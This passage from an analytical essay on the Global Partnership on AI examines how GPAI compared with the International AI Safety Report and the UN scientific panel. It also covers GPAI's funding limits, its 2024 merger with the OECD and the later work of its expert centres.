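Leaders did seek scientific advice on AI. Two months after von der Leyen's speech, the governments at the Bletchley Park summit backed an international review of the science of AI safety, which became the International AI Safety Report. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which issued its first report in July 2026.

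It is less certain that they would have held back if GPAI had done better. Governments created a separate scientific panel for biodiversity in 2012, and nobody took that as proof that the IPCC had failed. The new bodies on AI also meet needs that GPAI was not designed for, as a comparison shows:

| | GPAI's experts, to 2024 | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
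| Mandate | Applied projects and advice on responsible AI | Review the evidence on what general-purpose AI systems can do and what risks they pose | Review research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Authors | About 150 part-time volunteers | More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio | 40 experts |
| Independence | Governments approved the projects; experts gave personal opinions | Writers decide the content; governments nominate advisers | Members serve in a personal capacity; the General Assembly appoints them |
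| Output | Reports, recommendations and tools on many separate subjects | Full reports in 2025 and 2026, without policy recommendations | A yearly report that is meant to inform policy without prescribing it |

The UN panel gives all 193 member states a say, which a partnership of 28 countries and the EU could not do. The countries that wanted such a panel would probably have asked for one however good GPAI's reports were. The safety report covers dangers from highly capable general-purpose systems, which received much less political attention when GPAI's founders chose their four themes.

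These differences weaken the argument as it applies to the UN, but they do not explain von der Leyen's call. She asked for a panel on both the risks and the benefits of AI, with the same mix of participants that Canada and France had proposed in 2018. Lack of time alone does not explain GPAI's position either, since the IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, two years after it was founded. The conclusion therefore holds in a limited form. By 2023 leaders did not look to GPAI for a general account of what AI research showed, though it could still be useful on particular subjects such as data trusts.

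Governments also influence the newer bodies. The UN Secretary-General proposes the panel's members and the General Assembly votes on them, so a scientist whom many governments disliked might never get a seat. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, which spreads the seats widely but means scientific merit is not the only criterion. The United States voted against the appointments in February 2026. GPAI's governments instead approved the projects, and so decided which questions the experts would study.

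Bengio's career shows how the work of assessment moved from GPAI to the safety report. He had been GPAI's best-known recruit, but by November 2023 he was no longer on its list of responsible AI experts and was about to take charge of the safety report. He still helped write the journal version of the detection proposal, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues' *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (2023), as did Stuart Russell, another prominent AI researcher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes that article among its more than 1,200 references, alongside a 2024 paper arguing that generative AI can remove watermarks. GPAI's experts had contributed to the evidence on detection, but readers had to look outside GPAI to see it weighed against other research.

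## Money, control and the 2024 merger with the OECD

GPAI controlled very few of the resources its experts worked with. The OECD hosted its secretariat under an agreement with only two members, Canada and France. The working groups relied on CEIMIA in Montreal, which Canada and Quebec funded, and on a Paris centre that France funded at Inria, its national computer science institute.

Andrew Wyckoff argued in his Brookings article that Canada and France had really wanted to lead an independent institution. In his view, this structure put two countries in charge of all the substantive work, gave others no clear way to contribute, and left member governments feeling that GPAI was not theirs.

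CEIMIA's goals lend this some support. One of the five objectives in its first strategic plan was to showcase the AI sectors of Quebec and Canada, and CEIMIA reported that 56% of its projects up to March 2024 involved Canadian experts or organisations. That is reasonable for a centre funded by Canadian taxpayers, but members such as Poland and Mexico had nothing comparable. The members formally had control because their Council approved the projects, but this did not give them staff to develop projects themselves. Japan avoided this problem by paying for its own centre, which opened on 1 July 2024 at NICT, a national research institute for communications technology.

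### What GPAI had to spend

Wyckoff also complained about money. Countries had joined expecting that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind, and the need for more became clear only slowly. He blamed uncertainty about funding for frequent staff turnover and a loss of early momentum. He estimated that a new international body needs at least USD 5 million to 7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

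By 2024 the contribution to GPAI's secretariat was EUR 54,000 per member. If all 29 members, including the EU, had paid in full, the secretariat would have received:

29 × EUR 54,000 = EUR 1,566,000 a year

That is about USD 1.7 million, or between a quarter and a third of what Wyckoff recommended.

The comparison is a little unfair to GPAI, because the centres had separate budgets. Ottawa promised the Montreal centre up to C$10 million over five years, on top of C$5 million from Quebec, according to BetaKit's *Canadian, Quebec governments pledge $15 million to create AI centre in Montréal*. Spread evenly over five years, the total is at most C$3 million a year, or roughly USD 2.2 million. Comparable figures for Paris and Tokyo are hard to find. If France spent about as much as Canada, GPAI and its centres together had around USD 6 million a year, which is within Wyckoff's range. But GPAI's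 members as a group did not control most of that money.

Wyckoff also wrote that foreign governments find it nearly impossible to give money to another government's centre. This is too strong, since the United Kingdom and Singapore had given CEIMIA about C$6.9 million by March 2024. But the money was for particular projects and did nothing to stabilise the secretariat.

### Six months to find a new home

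The hosting agreement was due to end in December 2023. GPAI's members spent that year negotiating a replacement but failed to agree on one, according to the concept note GPAI (2024) approved the following June. They extended the old agreement by six months, to 30 June 2024. At the New Delhi summit in December, ministers set up a small working group on GPAI's future and promised to strengthen its "unique and independent identity".

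The group began with 18 members and met five times between January and May. On 7 March it put two options to the Executive Council, which prepared decisions for the ministers:

- keep GPAI's structure but move the secretariat out of the OECD, or
- create a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name.

The Executive Council chose the joint partnership that day. It asked the group to keep GPAI's identity and brand, include a wide range of countries, ensure the new body served its members, and give experts and the centres a role. The note does not explain the choice, but staying independent would have meant finding a new host in less than four months for a secretariat with at most EUR 1.6 million a year.

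The last steps were rushed. On 4 June the Executive Council approved the plan on condition that it clarify the centres' role. A member, unnamed in the note, then asked for more detail on equal treatment and oversight of the budget. The council approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment in writing, with silence counting as consent. The hosting agreement ran out two days later.

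The merger had therefore already happened when ministers arrived in New Delhi on 3 July to announce it. GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Participation in GPAI Mid-year Summit and Global IndiaAI Summit 2024* (2024) describes the meeting as an ad hoc summit following the agreement. In the declaration that GPAI published there, the ministers both recalled their promise of an independent identity and announced the partnership with the OECD.

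### The new rules

| | Until June 2024 | Since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | At the OECD, under an agreement with Canada and France | One OECD secretariat for the whole partnership |
| Secretariat's money | EUR 54,000 per member | Mainly the OECD's core budget, plus EUR 20,000 from each member that does not pay into it |
| Drafting of reports | Experts, with help from the centres | The secretariat, in consultation with experts |
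| Approval | Governments approved projects; experts gave personal opinions | All members must agree before a report carries the GPAI name |
| Business, unions and civil society | Seats on a Steering Committee that drew up work plans | Observers in the Plenary, and seats on a Steering Group that prepares proposals but decides nothing |
| The centres | Support for the four working groups | Observers, with projects of their own under an affiliated brand |

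Members take part "on equal footing", so Senegal has the same say in the Plenary as the United States. This mattered most to the six members outside the OECD, including India, which chaired GPAI at the time.

Their equality is limited, though, because the budget that GPAI's members approve becomes part of the OECD's overall budget, which the OECD's own members adopt. India and France have an equal say within GPAI, but only France has a say in the OECD's budget. The eight member countries now outside the OECD pay EUR 20,000 each, or EUR 160,000 a year in total, about a tenth of what the old fees could have raised. The lower fee makes membership easier for a country like Senegal, but it also leaves GPAI dependent on the OECD for nearly all of its secretariat's money.

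### What approval does to independence

In 2023 the experts proposed that developers be able to detect their models' output. Under the new rules, GPAI could publish such a proposal in its own name only if 46 countries and the EU agreed to it, so a single government that disliked new duties for developers could stop it. The secretariat would also draft the text. The experts could instead use the affiliated brand, but they would have to notify the members through the secretariat, allow three weeks for comments and find other funding, because GPAI's budget does not cover affiliated projects.

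In practice, experts publishing under the affiliated brand can write what they think, but only on their own behalf, much as they could before 2024. They have lost the GPAI name itself, which is now reserved for work that every member government has accepted.

Governments approve GPAI's reports, just as they approve the IPCC's summaries. But the IPCC's governments argue over a draft by scientists, while GPAI's members argue over one by OECD staff. A GPAI report approved this way has more weight with ministries than one by volunteers, but it is less likely to include findings that a government does not want to hear. The 2018 promise that the group would work independently was meant to allow such findings.

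### Rescue, absorption or a better route to policy

The merger looks like a rescue in terms of timing and money, because GPAI was about to lose its host and could not easily have afforded another. It still has a secretariat, ministerial meetings and new members. But closure was not the only alternative to the merger, since the working group had offered a way for GPAI to continue outside the OECD.

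Wyckoff thought the merger would give GPAI a better way to influence policy, because its work would feed directly into OECD recommendations, which are not binding but which many governments follow. The new rules support him in one respect, since they let the Plenary approve guidance documents and policy frameworks, whereas the 2022 terms of reference kept GPAI away from high-level AI policy. Officials are also more likely to use a text they have negotiated, but there is little evidence that they have done so. According to the OECD summary of their February 2026 meeting, GPAI's ministers praised the partnership for building "important bridges between research and AI policy development", but the summary does not name a policy that changed as a result.

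The OECD may also have simply absorbed GPAI and kept the name. The OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* presents the merger as a response to AI initiatives that might overlap or diverge, and the larger body could remove an overlap by taking over the smaller one. The declaration from the ministers' meeting in Belgrade in December 2024 confirmed GPAI as the official name, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty" (GPAI, 2024). The ministers also praised Serbia's continuing efforts to build consensus on the new model, which they had announced five months earlier.

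The reports published since the merger are better evidence than the declarations. The OECD's *AI Openness* (2025) is a policymakers' guide to models whose trained parameters anyone can download. The OECD's working party on AI discussed an outline in November 2023 and a draft in June 2024, before the merger. GPAI's members discussed the report in December 2024 and approved it in June 2025. The OECD then introduced it as a new report by "the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) at the OECD", though it would almost certainly have appeared without GPAI.

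Work on a February 2026 paper about agentic AI, meaning systems of coordinated AI agents that pursue complex goals with little supervision, began after the merger. Two OECD staff members prepared it, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, and GPAI's Plenary discussed it in November 2025. The staff members compared definitions from 18 sources. All 18 mentioned objectives, but only four mentioned data. They also set out four levels of autonomy, from systems that only make recommendations to systems that act entirely alone. Because the paper reviews existing work, it is closer to a scientific assessment than most of what GPAI's experts produced before 2024, although its subject is narrow.

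Without GPAI, the OECD would probably have written a similar paper with fewer outside views. Sixteen national delegations commented, including Brazil, Singapore and Saudi Arabia, which are not in the OECD, and more than 190 experts attended a workshop on the subject. The OECD has since interviewed organisations that build or use such systems for *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026).

Much of the programme ministers discussed in February 2026 has a similar background. They wanted to expand the Policy Navigator, which tracks public policies on AI, and to add open-source tools to a catalogue for trustworthy AI. The Navigator and the catalogue both belong to the OECD's online observatory, and Wyckoff had credited the OECD with assembling such tools before the merger. Ministers also backed live data on computing power and investment, and a policy toolkit developed with countries outside GPAI.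 Any of these could be an ordinary OECD project. Agriculture is the most likely exception, because GPAI's ministers had made it a priority in New Delhi in 2023.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The best-known item on the programme came from the G7. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, its leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process and welcomed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions on matters such as risk evaluation, security and labelling of AI-generated content. The G7 then asked the OECD to create a way for organisations to report publicly on how they apply the code.

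The framework opened in February 2025 and attracted 25 reports that year, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. Participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (OECD, 2025). The OECD apparently thought the early answers could be easier to compare, since the revised version of May 2026 combines tick-box answers with written descriptions. The revised version is also simpler for small firms and takes account of AI agents. The framework received 31 reports between June and September 2026.

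Participation is voluntary, and organisations describe their own practices, so a report is evidence of what a company is willing to say in public but does not prove what it does. Governments can still compare several developers' answers to the same question, which is more useful in practice than many of GPAI's earlier recommendations.

GPAI's ministers count the framework among their key projects and want more organisations to use it. But the G7 gave the job to the OECD, whose staff designed and revised the framework, and none of that work required GPAI. GPAI adds a wider group of governments with an interest in the results, including India and Brazil, which do not belong to the G7.

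Judging by the official programme, the merger is best described as the OECD absorbing GPAI. GPAI usefully lets more countries comment on the OECD's work, but most of that work would exist without GPAI.

### The centres after the merger

The three expert centres, by contrast, exist because of GPAI. Inria and NICT are older institutes, but both set up their centres to support the partnership, and CEIMIA (2026) traces its origins to Canada's role as a founding member. The centres' home countries still fund them. They now work as a network under the affiliated brand, and their projects begin at an annual workshop and move through research and testing to training. The OECD coordinates the official policy projects. CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activités* presents this division of labour as a strength, because the centres can be more exploratory than a programme that needs every government's consent.

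Some of the results are substantial. CEIMIA and the Centre for AI and Climate developed Weave, an open platform for electricity data, with more than £1.2 million from the British government. It holds over two billion rows of smart-meter readings from more than two million British homes, and people in over 40 countries have downloaded its data. The Tokyo centre has produced a toolkit on the risks of general-purpose AI and how to reduce them, which it showed to the public in June 2025 (GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center, *Exhibiting at NICT Open House 2025*, 2025). The work that most clearly depended on GPAI's creation is now outside its official programme.

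The centres could still pass ideas to the governments. In May 2025 the Tokyo centre brought together more than 170 people from 41 countries, 12% of them from Africa. GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025) describes their proposals, which included a consortium to build datasets for neglected languages, "living labs" for AI in poorer countries, and a detailed map of how governance frameworks correspond. Participants also wanted better access to open-source tools for AI safety. The centres reported all this to the Plenary in June. Only the open-source tools have a clear counterpart among the key projects that ministers discussed eight months later, and the OECD was already running a catalogue of tools.

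The next workshop, in Brazil in May 2026, drew 75 people from just over fifteen countries. It set priorities for the centres' own work plan, and its topics reflected Canadian priorities, according to CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). CEIMIA had made finding new sources of income a goal for 2025–26, and it now intends to align its future work with Canada's national AI strategy. This may help secure its funding, but it will make it harder for other members to see CEIMIA as the "neutral broker" it calls itself. It also leaves Wyckoff's complaint about national control unresolved in the part of GPAI where experts have the most freedom.
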